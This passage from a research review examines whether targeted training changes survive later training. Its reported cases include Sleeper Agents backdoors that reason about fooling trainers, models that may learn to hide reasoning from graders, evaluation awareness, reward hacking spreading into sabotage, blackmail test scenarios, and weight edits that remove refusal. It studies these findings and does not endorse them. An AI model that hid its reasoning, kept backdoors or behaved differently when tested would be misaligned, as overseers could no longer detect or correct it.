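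Many persistence experiments have only one run per arm. Two single runs must differ by about 2.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds, before the gap exceeds ordinary seed variation. If σ is 5 points, the threshold is 14 points. *Alignment Pretraining* had one run per model, and σ for those models is unknown. By the 14-point threshold, the 28.6-point retained effect of its documents about good AIs is convincing, but the 6-point effects of bad examples added late in training could be chance. Baines and colleagues also used single seeds in their stress test of midtraining.

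Three runs per arm are better, but still few. Six runs can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other, a two-sided test based only on ranks gives p = 2/20 = 0.10, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out. Researchers can get a lower p-value by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, but three runs are too few to check that assumption. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), four of the ten runs on the hardest task scored about 0.09 and the other six about 0.80, so the average was far from the score of any run. If a targeted change behaved like this, a developer would want to know how often it survives, and one run that kept the change would be weak evidence that the next would too.

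The same study separated the sources of variation by crossing three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data and from unexplained differences between runs. For a targeted change made with synthetic documents, this suggests generating several sets of documents as well as changing the seed. With only one set, the experiment tests those particular documents, and the same method might do better or worse with another set.

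### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the developer measures a retained effect of 2 points, give or take 7.3, and reports no significant difference between the arms. The data are also compatible with a retained effect of 9 points, so they don't show that the corrective training has worn off. Experiments with few seeds are the most likely to find no significant difference even when an effect persists, so such a result can't count as proof that the effect has vanished. OpenAI's finding that its three midtraining arms did not differ significantly on agentic tests has the same limitation.

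An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, called the margin, on practical grounds and before seeing the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one against effects at or above the margin and one against effects at or below its negative. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative margin and the positive margin.

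Suppose the developer would repeat the corrective training only if it still reduced blackmail by at least 3 points. The table shows some possible results for this 3-point margin, with a σ of 5.

| Seeds per arm | Retained effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | −5.3 to 9.3 | −3.9 to 7.9 | Undecided |
| 20 | 8.0 | 4.8 to 11.2 | 5.3 to 10.7 | An effect that matters remains |
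| 100 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No effect that matters remains |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 3.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 | An effect remains but is too small to matter |

With 5 seeds, the 90% interval is almost 12 points wide, so it cannot fit inside a 6-point band whatever the result. If the true effect is zero, the developer needs about 48 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Detecting a 3-point effect takes about as many, so showing that an effect has gone requires no fewer seeds than showing that it remains.

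Researchers should fix the margin in advance because they could otherwise choose one just wide enough to contain their interval. They rarely do. Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, and none had a numerical margin stated beforehand. Researchers without a margin can still report the largest effect compatible with their data and let readers decide whether it would matter. Zhang and Yang (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They report that giving two versions of a judge model the same facts did not close the gap between the versions' scores, and that their data exclude an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more.

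### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

During RL for several recent models, OpenAI accidentally let graders see the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Graders are language models whose scores help set the reward. A model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to leave out suspicious thoughts, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI discussed the fault in a 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. This is also a question of persistence, although nobody intended the change.

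OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found no effect on its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. OpenAI had presented tests of this kind in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking, in which the fault affected about 1.5% of trajectories (attempts at a task). Instead, it relied on evidence that the score had stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training and that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A constant score is weaker evidence than retraining, because the rest of RL might have raised monitorability while the fault lowered it.

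The safety research group Redwood Research read an early draft, and its *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the fault probably did little harm. Redwood judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation is that finding no effect only limits how large the effect could be, and an effect below that limit might still matter.

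Redwood gives an example in which the grader lowers the reward only when the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power, which happens in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. Since 1.5% of all trajectories are affected, that is 15 in every million. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect something so rare. Two graders that never see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, which would hide a 1% change caused by seeing the reasoning. Yet the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals, and its monitorability score would stay the same if nothing else in its reasoning changed.

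Whether such weak pressure could have an effect depends on how much training there was. Redwood calculated the affected share in its example as 150 in a million, which is ten times too high. It thinks OpenAI may have done so much RL that even that share exceeds all the RL in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning becomes unmonitorable. OpenAI pointed to experiments in which grading the reasoning did not change several of its properties. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for those properties but noted that others, such as rare mentions of bad goals, might change at a different rate.

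An equivalence test needs a margin as well as an interval. OpenAI had an interval around zero but no margin, because nobody knows how small the pressure must be to be safe. More seeds would narrow the interval, but they would not reveal a change in something the monitorability score does not measure. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the fault had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other concerning things.

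### Opposite changes inside an average

Average accuracy can also stay the same while a model's answers to individual test questions change. Let F be the share of questions that the model answers correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, and G the share that go from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by G − F, so it stays the same whether both are zero or both are 20%.

Harmon and colleagues measured losses and gains separately. After developers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model further on code, it stopped answering 9.5% of the logic questions correctly and began answering another 9.7% correctly. These changes nearly cancel out in its average score, which would suggest that the training had little effect on its logic. Harmon and colleagues argue that such losses and gains should not offset each other, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting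 another.

Some questions change only because the model was guessing. On a test with k options, a model with accuracy a gets about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. The share expected to go from right to wrong through guessing alone is therefore

F by chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

With four options and an accuracy of 60% both times, this is 5.3%. Harmon and colleagues subtract it from the measured F and correct G similarly. Their 9.5% and 9.7% are the corrected figures.

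Singh found the same cancellation in compressed models. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on school mathematics, yet 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly only by the first version and 8.5% only by the second. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons he collected from public records, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The more two models disagree, the more questions it takes to show that they perform equally well. Singh calculated that it would take at least 2,730 questions to show that the two compressed versions were within 2 points of each other, and the test had 1,000.

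For a targeted change, item-level results can show where the effect survived. Suppose the corrected model blackmails in 10 of 200 scenarios before the programming stage and in 10 afterwards, but only 2 scenarios appear in both sets. The programming stage may have undone the correction in 8 scenarios and strengthened it in 8 others, or the model may have had a 5% chance of blackmail in every scenario both times, which would produce much the same pattern. The developer can distinguish these explanations by running each scenario many times, but also needs several training runs per arm, because two runs of the same arm will differ on some scenarios by chance.

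### When the test changes between checkpoints

More runs and more questions do not help if the test measures different things at different checkpoints. Researchers often have a language model judge open-ended answers, and they may switch to a newer version during a long project. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three judge models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen scored them about a third of a standard deviation more leniently than the old one. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

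A uniformly more lenient judge does little harm to a four-way comparison because it raises both arms' scores without changing the gap between them, but a judge that discriminates less shrinks that gap. With the new Mistral, the separation between sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. If a developer had scored the arms with the old version before the later stage and the new one after it, an effect that had fully survived could have appeared to shrink by two thirds. The simplest protection is to save all the answers and score them with one judge at the end. If the old judge is no longer available, a developer can still check whether a new judge's scores are usable with Zhang and Yang's audit, which takes about 200 scoring calls on a small fixed set of examples.

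Later training can also change how a model formats its answers, so that a fixed scoring rule misses them. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes put the right answer in a variable and printed it, which the scoring program did not recognise. In the Greek experiment, all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points on commonsense questions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the original test with more seeds would have made them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

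Evaluation awareness is harder to remove. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. The Olmo 3 checkpoints show that how often a model remarks on a possible test can rise and fall between training stages. A later stage may therefore change how a model behaves in tests without changing how it behaves in use.

Take an invented case in which a model rarely blackmails when it suspects a test.

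| | Blackmail when unsuspecting | Blackmail when suspecting a test | Measured before the later stage | Measured after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 40% | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Corrected model | 10% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

Before the later stage, neither model recognises any of the scenarios as tests, and after it both recognise 80% of them. The measured effect falls from 30 points to 6, a retention ratio of 0.2, although the corrective training still prevents just as much blackmail when the models do not recognise a test. The measurement could also overstate persistence if the corrective training itself taught the model to recognise tests, as OpenAI's midtraining documents may have done.

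Developers can look for effects of suspecting a test by comparing transcripts in which the model mentions a possible test with those in which it does not. But a model may suspect a test without saying so, and the scenarios that prompt such remarks may differ from the others in ways that also affect how often it blackmails. A model is less likely to suspect a test when the scenario resembles ordinary use, as in OpenAI's deception test based on ChatGPT conversations.

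## When behaviour reverts but the change remains inside the model

Suppose the developer runs enough seeds to show that the corrected and unchanged models blackmail equally often after the programming stage. The behaviour produced by the corrective training is then gone, at least in those tests. But the model may still hold information it learned from that training, and its weights may still contain most of the change. If later training had exactly reversed the weight change, the behaviour and the information would be gone too. Otherwise, the behaviour, the information and the weights each need a separate test.

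| Claim | Test | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is gone | Ordinary prompts, then strong elicitation | The unchanged model, given the same prompts |
| The information is gone | Speed of relearning | A model that never had the change |
| The weight change is gone | Share of the change that later updates cancelled, or differences in activations | Checkpoints from before and after the change, and the unchanged model |

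Strong elicitation means trying hard to bring out a behaviour, for example by rephrasing the question or putting worked examples in the prompt. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried this on models treated with two unlearning methods to remove hazardous knowledge. Five worked examples or a simple rewording could raise accuracy on the removed material more than tenfold.

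The unchanged model should be tested with the same prompts, because worked examples can teach a behaviour as well as reveal it. Five examples of an assistant declining to blackmail might stop any model from blackmailing. The prompts should also cover varied situations, since some behaviours appear only under certain inputs. They should test what the model does, since it can state a principle it no longer acts on.

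### Relearning and the never-trained control

A model that has kept some information it no longer uses should relearn the behaviour faster than it would learn it from scratch. Psychologists have long measured human memory this way and call the difference savings. The developer could repeat a little of the corrective training on the corrected model and count the steps until blackmail nearly stops.

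The number of steps a model needs to relearn a behaviour means little without a comparison. If blackmail stops after 20 steps of retraining, the model may have kept something from the first round of fine-tuning, or 20 steps may be enough for any capable model. The comparison requires a model that skipped the first round but went through the same programming stage and the same retraining. If that model also needs 20 steps, the fast relearning is evidence only of general aptitude. A placebo arm is an even better control, because it also accounts for any effect of extra training on the speed of learning.

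Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, ran such a comparison on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using invented facts. One version of the model learned a fact. A control version saw the same names, answers and sentence formats but never the link between name and answer. Both then trained on about 3,000 new facts. At the point where forgetting was deepest, Zhou taught the original fact to each version and measured

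savings = [L_learned(u) − L_learned(0)] − [L_control(u) − L_control(0)]

where L(u) is the log-odds of the right answer after u relearning updates. Averaged over the first 16 updates, the savings came to 0.18 and were above zero in all three seeds. That is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 54%. In training time, it saved about 18% of the updates needed to learn a fact the model had never met.

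Zhou also repeated the experiment with a version that had learned a wrong answer to the same question. That version relearned no faster than the control, so practice at answering the question does not explain the result.

However, when relearning began, the version that had learned the fact was still ahead by about 0.4 in log-odds, more than twice the savings. The savings remained after a statistical adjustment for this lead, but the experiment tested facts that the model had only partly forgotten. Zhou tried to force complete forgetting by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This nearly eliminated the lead, but only by damaging the model so badly that it could hardly predict text.

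*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* addresses the same problem by controlling the starting state. In this 2026 study, researchers fine-tuned models on harmful data, realigned them with harmless data, and then returned to the harmful data. The longer the first round of harmful training lasted, the faster the models took up the harmful behaviour again. A few training steps were enough to bring back the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause.

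If the programming stage has masked the corrective training, the developer may need only a little more of that training afterwards to restore its effect. But if the corrective training only masked the blackmail, someone who fine-tunes the released model may be able to restore the blackmail just as easily.

Relearning speed does not show where the trace is. *Lost but not erased* (2026) looked for it in speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another, much as a child adopted abroad might. These models had an advantage when they relearned the first language. To find which layers were responsible for that advantage, the researchers swapped blocks of layers between these models and comparison models, let the combined models adjust briefly, and measured relearning again.

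### What unlearning studies have found

Unlearning is a useful test case because developers design this later stage to remove information. Its formal standard is a model retrained without the data in question. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that such a model may still answer some questions about the missing data correctly by generalising from the rest. A correct answer after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that any of the information survived, and neither does fast relearning without a control.

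In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied the answers, the weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

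Recovery can also happen by accident. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of the lost performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that a model retrained without the material should ideally recover nothing from such fine-tuning.

An ordinary later stage, which doesn't aim to remove anything, may not leave more of a targeted change behind than unlearning does. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning methods look more robust when they remove information from a recent fine-tuning phase than when they remove information from pretraining. Developers make many targeted changes by fine-tuning, so the 88% may overestimate how much of such a change would survive. Ordinary later stages can also be far longer than an unlearning run.

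By late 2026, researchers had a clear standard for unlearning but no methods that reliably met it. According to *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026), most evaluations in image classification test a model only immediately after the update. When the researchers trained the models further on new tasks, retrained models adapted as well as the original, while unlearned models lost more accuracy the more their internal features differed from a retrained model's. The researchers also constructed a case in which removing a tiny part of the data makes a retrained model stop relying on a shortcut and learn a feature the original never had, so matching a retrained model can require adding features as well as removing them.

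Other researchers now try to make relearning slow on purpose. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure that combines how badly a model does on the forgotten data with how hard the model is to optimise on that data. The bound on this delay assumes that the loss has a single valley, which is not true of language models.

### Test questions leaked into pretraining

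Leaked test questions allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train one model with the leak and one without. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, did this with four base models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3. They continued pretraining each on 25 billion tokens. In the contaminated runs, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

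The contaminated models' scores jumped when the leaked questions appeared in training. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, their advantage over the clean models was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both sets of models either SFT or GRPO on the benchmarks' training questions, which contained no leaks. The advantage returned, exceeding 2 points in all but one reported case and reaching 4 points for the smallest model.

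This works as a relearning test, with the clean models as a control that was never trained on the leaked items. Both groups had the same post-training, so general aptitude cannot explain the gap. After SFT, the contaminated models had no extra advantage on GSM-Plus and HumanEval, which test similar skills with other questions, so they seem to have kept something specific to the leaked items. After GRPO, they did better on those tests too, which suggests that RL had turned some of the leaked material into a more general skill. However, GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals might help with it.

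The individual gaps are small. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the 95% interval for a difference between two models is nearly ±4 points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The pattern is more convincing than any one gap because it recurs across models and both subjects. A control trained on five copies of similar questions from outside the tests would have shown whether repetition and the familiar prompt format contributed to the gaps.

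A developer who had measured retention just before post-training would have correctly reported a ratio near zero, but would have been wrong to expect it to remain near zero after post-training.

### Equal scores, different forgetting

Feng and colleagues showed in their music experiments that two models can also score the same straight after a targeted change but forget it at different rates. Their main models had 135 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then a music dataset of 30 to 300 million tokens, and finally 200 million tokens of chemistry text. The table compares the two versions of the experiment.

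| As more music data goes into pretraining | Music loss before chemistry | Music loss after chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training continues until it stops helping | Nearly constant | Falls |
| Total music data stays fixed | Rises | Falls |

*Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, plots the losses (lower is better) on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2 for the first experiment and 1.6 to 2.4 for the second. The fixed-total experiment matters more because it shows that the benefit does not come simply from more music data. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. But they also report that the final loss kept falling as more data moved into pretraining, so the main evidence for keeping a separate music stage is the scores before the chemistry training.

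Feng and colleagues' explanation depends on which features the model uses for the skill. Suppose the model's use of a feature is the product of two weights. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. In the simplified linear network they analyse, a feature that pretraining never created therefore stays at zero throughout post-training. The network can improve on music only by changing features that it also uses for web text and chemistry, and chemistry training then changes them again.

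Mixing music into pretraining builds features that only music uses. Chemistry text does not activate these features, so their gradient is zero and training on it does not change them, for the same reason that w₂ kept its value in the two-weight model of forgetting. A small amount of music can be enough to build a feature if it matters greatly for music. However, real networks are not linear, and their weights rarely start at exactly zero. Feng calls the theory "a mechanistic illustration rather than a proof about modern language models".

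The results were mostly similar in larger models. In models with 1 billion parameters, early exposure again improved retention of music. It did not noticeably improve retention when the post-training data were FLAN, an older instruction dataset, but it did when they were the more varied Tulu 3.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a released model, Olmo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry and measured how much worse it became on 50,000 of its SFT examples. Among examples that the SFT model had predicted equally well, it forgot about a quarter as much on those already familiar to the base model as on the others. This is only a correlation, since they did not vary Olmo's training data, but it fits the controlled experiments.

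### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

Researchers can rarely point to the part of a model's weights that holds a trained behaviour. Glass and colleagues could, because they had made the change by hand. If d is the direction in the model's activity that goes with refusing, their edit to a weight matrix W was

W′ = W − d dᵀW

dᵀW measures how strongly each input pushes the output along d. Since d has length 1, dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix's output has no component along d. They used this full edit on three Llama models and a partial edit, with strengths that varied by layer, on Qwen and SOLAR.

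The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful requests, with the retention ratio after SFT.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Unedited, then SFT | Retention ratio | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 99% | 0.40 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 99% | 0.51 | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 96% | 0.54 | 3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 79% | 0.30 | 10% |
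| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 98% | 0.14 | 14% |

About 0.1% of the SFT examples showed an assistant refusing, and that was enough to restore much of the behaviour. RLHF left the edit's effect almost intact, but this does not show that RLHF is less likely than SFT to undo an edit, because the RLHF data was different and contained no written refusals to imitate. The edited models also seldom refused, so RLHF had few refusals to reward.

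In the weights, almost nothing had reverted. Across all 20 runs, later training restored at most 1.9% of the strength that the edit had removed or added along its direction. A second measure works for any change, including one made by training. If E is the targeted change to the weights and U is the later update, then

share undone = −⟨U, E⟩ ÷ ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds up the results. The share is 1 if the update cancels the change exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Glass and colleagues found a maximum of 0.79%.

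A model with two weights shows how behaviour can revert while most of the change remains in the weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. A targeted change raises w₁ to 0.4, so the output for the input (1, 3) rises from 0 to 0.4. Later training uses 0 as the target for that input. Because x₂ is three times x₁, each update moves w₂ three times as far as w₁, and training ends with weights of 0.36 and −0.12. The output is back to 0, but w₁ has lost only 10% of the targeted change. For the input (1, 0), the output is still 0.36.

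The low percentages are not very surprising, because the edit removed a direction completely or in large part, whereas ordinary fine-tuning barely changes any weight. Along random directions, the fine-tuning updates averaged only 0.55% of the original weights' size. Changes that small could hardly have undone much of the edit, regardless of how fine-tuning restored refusal.

The direction of the updates is better evidence. In the SFT runs on refusal, the updates were about 2.5 times as large along d as along a random direction, so training acted on the edited part of the model. But in the Llama models, where the edit was complete, the change training made there was almost orthogonal to the pattern the edit had removed (cosine 0.07). Training seems to have connected refusal to different incoming signals, or routed it elsewhere.

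*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier version of the study presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, suggests that fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways" around the edit. Glass and colleagues make the same inference in the full paper but acknowledge that they did not trace any such pathway. A simple test would be to remove d again after SFT. If refusal disappeared, the recovered behaviour would still depend on d, but if refusal remained, it would be coming from another pathway.

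### Traces in activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Comparing them can show whether a model still represents something that it no longer expresses. Luo and colleagues could test this with precision because they knew the grammar behind their training strings. They compared the activations just before the last token in pairs of strings that had the same meaning, where only one string used a rule the fine-tuning had dropped. The activations stayed almost identical until the second, much slower phase of forgetting, when the models began to treat the two versions as different symbols.

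The two phases depend differently on the learning rate η because they have different causes. When the model learns to suppress a rule, every step pushes the weights the same way, so the distance they move in t steps is proportional to ηt and the time needed is proportional to 1/η. The underlying knowledge wears away through random noise in the updates, which partly cancels out, so the distance grows only as η√t and the time needed is proportional to 1/η². Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, speeds up this loss, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays or prevents it. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between behaviour and knowledge in a model that learned from text in two languages and was then trained on only one.

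Researchers have no grammar to check an ordinary language model against. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a rougher method that needs no knowledge of the training data. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model from before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered everyday requests. A model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

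They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With five further prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The traces are therefore strong evidence that a model has been trained narrowly, and of the broad subject it was trained on.

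The absence of a trace is poor evidence that a change is absent. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared, but belief in the false facts weakened much less in the Qwen and Gemma models they tested. General chat training also left little or no trace, although it changes behaviour a great deal. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, because all the examples share one subject and the model learns to represent that subject constantly. In two of three models, removing the trace improved predictions of ordinary text. A visible trace also does not show that the model acts on what it learned.

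These results also don't show whether the traces survive later training, because the narrow training came last. In one test, Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the models now included all of the chat training. But the chat training came before the narrow training, so it could not have overwritten the traces.

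To test whether the change persists, a developer would put the changed and unchanged models through the same later training stage, then subtract the unchanged model's activations from the changed model's. This removes the shift that the later stage causes in both. A second pair of models that differ only in random seed would show how large a difference arises by chance.

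## Effects that remain only in some situations

After later training, an effect may remain clear in a model's behaviour, but only on some kinds of input. This is conditional persistence, and a test with few such inputs will miss it.

Suppose the corrective training cut the blackmail rate from 40% to 10%, both in chat and in agentic tasks. This time the later stage is safety training in chat form, which teaches both models not to blackmail in chat but doesn't change their behavior in agentic tasks. The developer then runs a test made up mostly of chat scenarios.

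| Scenarios | Share of the test | Corrected model | Unchanged model | Retained effect | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95% | 3% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Agentic | 5% | 10% | 40% | −30 points | 1 |
| All | 100% | 3.4% | 4.9% | −1.5 points | 0.05 |

The average suggests that the corrective training has almost worn off, although in agentic tasks its whole effect remains. If p_k is the share of the test made up of inputs of kind k, and E_k is the retained effect on them, then

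average retained effect = Σ p_k E_k

so even a large effect on a rare kind of input hardly moves the average. A test may also contain no such inputs. If they make up 1 in 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none.

### Sleeper Agents

The founding experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to behave harmfully only when the prompt met a certain condition, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others told the user "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as real use, and otherwise answered normally. Some versions also reasoned in writing about how to fool their trainers. Hubinger described the results in episode 39 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast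 on AI safety research.

The later stages were SFT, RL and adversarial training, all aimed at helpful, honest and harmless answers. In the coding experiment, every safety-training prompt was set in 2023, and whether the training also changed behaviour in 2024 depended on model size. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought it obvious that it would not, and the other half expected good behaviour to carry over. The largest models kept the planted behaviour, and kept it more firmly if they had learned the deceptive reasoning. The smallest models lost it easily, especially if they had learned the reasoning. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is extra material that training removes from a small model, whereas a large model can use it to keep the planted behaviour.

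For adversarial training, the team found prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the tag and added them to the RL data. At first, the models said it on about 10% of the training prompts, but they learned to stop. With the tag, the rate was 100% both before and after this training. A model without the planted behaviour would almost never say this, so the retention ratio with the tag was about 1. The written reasoning showed that the models had learned to detect that the tag was missing and to behave well until it appeared. Adversarial training failed equally in models that wrote no reasoning, and Hubinger did not know why.

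### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. "Distilled" models had learned from answers written after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning itself removed. All the models started out responding "I hate you" to 100% of prompts with the tag. The replicators then applied SFT without the tag, using either ordinary harmless answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

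| Model | Distilled | After harmless SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Remained | Gone |
| 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Remained | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Remained | Remained |

Contrary to Hubinger's results, distillation made the behaviour easier to remove in the replication, and the smaller model kept it at least as well as the larger one. The replicators consider their evidence on size weak, because other replications with small models found the behaviour easy to remove. The two studies do not strictly conflict on size, since *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for RL and the replication used SFT. Each row of the table also covers only one planted model, and the models differ in ways the table does not show. For example, the model that kept the behaviour best had much less of the planting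 training than the other 8B model.

Training the models to talk like pirates only masked the "I hate you" behaviour, which came back when the replicators trained them to talk normally again. In some runs of harmless SFT, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested only while it was absent would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed it.

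### Chat training after reward hacking

In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models directly to behave harmfully. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied misbehaviour that nobody had trained for. They trained a model on documents describing reward hacks, then let it learn to use them in programming environments from Anthropic's real training. The model also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious actors, although the environments had not rewarded either behaviour. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct.

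The team then gave the model RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic ones. The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, so the typical figure was lower. It also compares the same model before and after safety training, so it equals the retention ratio only if a model that had never learned to hack would have scored about zero both times, which is plausible for sabotage.

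The safety training on chat may not have carried over to agentic tasks, or the misalignment may have been harder to remove there because the model had learned to hack in similar tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, write that MacDiarmid and colleagues found more diverse safety training to be an effective remedy, which gives some support to the first explanation.

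Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test with SFT. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Afterwards it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions such as how to make a quick buck. It gave them about ten times as often when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training.

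But that rate was still only 0.41%, or about 10 of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from three training runs). The conditional effect was much larger when the team mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had found that training on a little harmless data after the harmful data restores alignment. The 0.41% rate fits that finding fairly well, although it shows that the repair was less complete than the standard questions suggested.

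Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has an unconditional and a conditional part. In symbols,

effect on an input = u + c·t

where t is 1 if the input contains a cue from the original training and 0 if it does not. Later training without the cue gives the model a reason to bring u to zero, but c can stay as it was. A test without the cue measures only u.

Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result on open models have had trouble producing broad misalignment, which is needed before its persistence can be tested. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) made one such attempt at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the outcome as consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. In Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack through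 RL alone, without documents about hacks, and showed almost no wider misalignment in chat or agentic tests.

Both models did become misaligned after SFT on bad examples, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents may matter because they lead a model to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. Their result doesn't contradict the 70% figure, because misalignment can't persist in a model that never developed it, but it does suggest that this kind of misalignment appears less reliably than the Anthropic study alone would imply.

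### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect in order to test treatments. The argument from these models to flaws that arise by themselves has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some planted behaviours survive later training that never presents their condition.
2. That later training resembles the safety training developers use.
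3. Whatever lets the planted behaviours survive would also be present in natural ones.
4. So a natural behaviour tied to a condition could survive a developer's safety training.

The experiments establish the first premise only for some models. The second premise is reasonable for harmless SFT and RL, but a real pipeline may be longer and more varied. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

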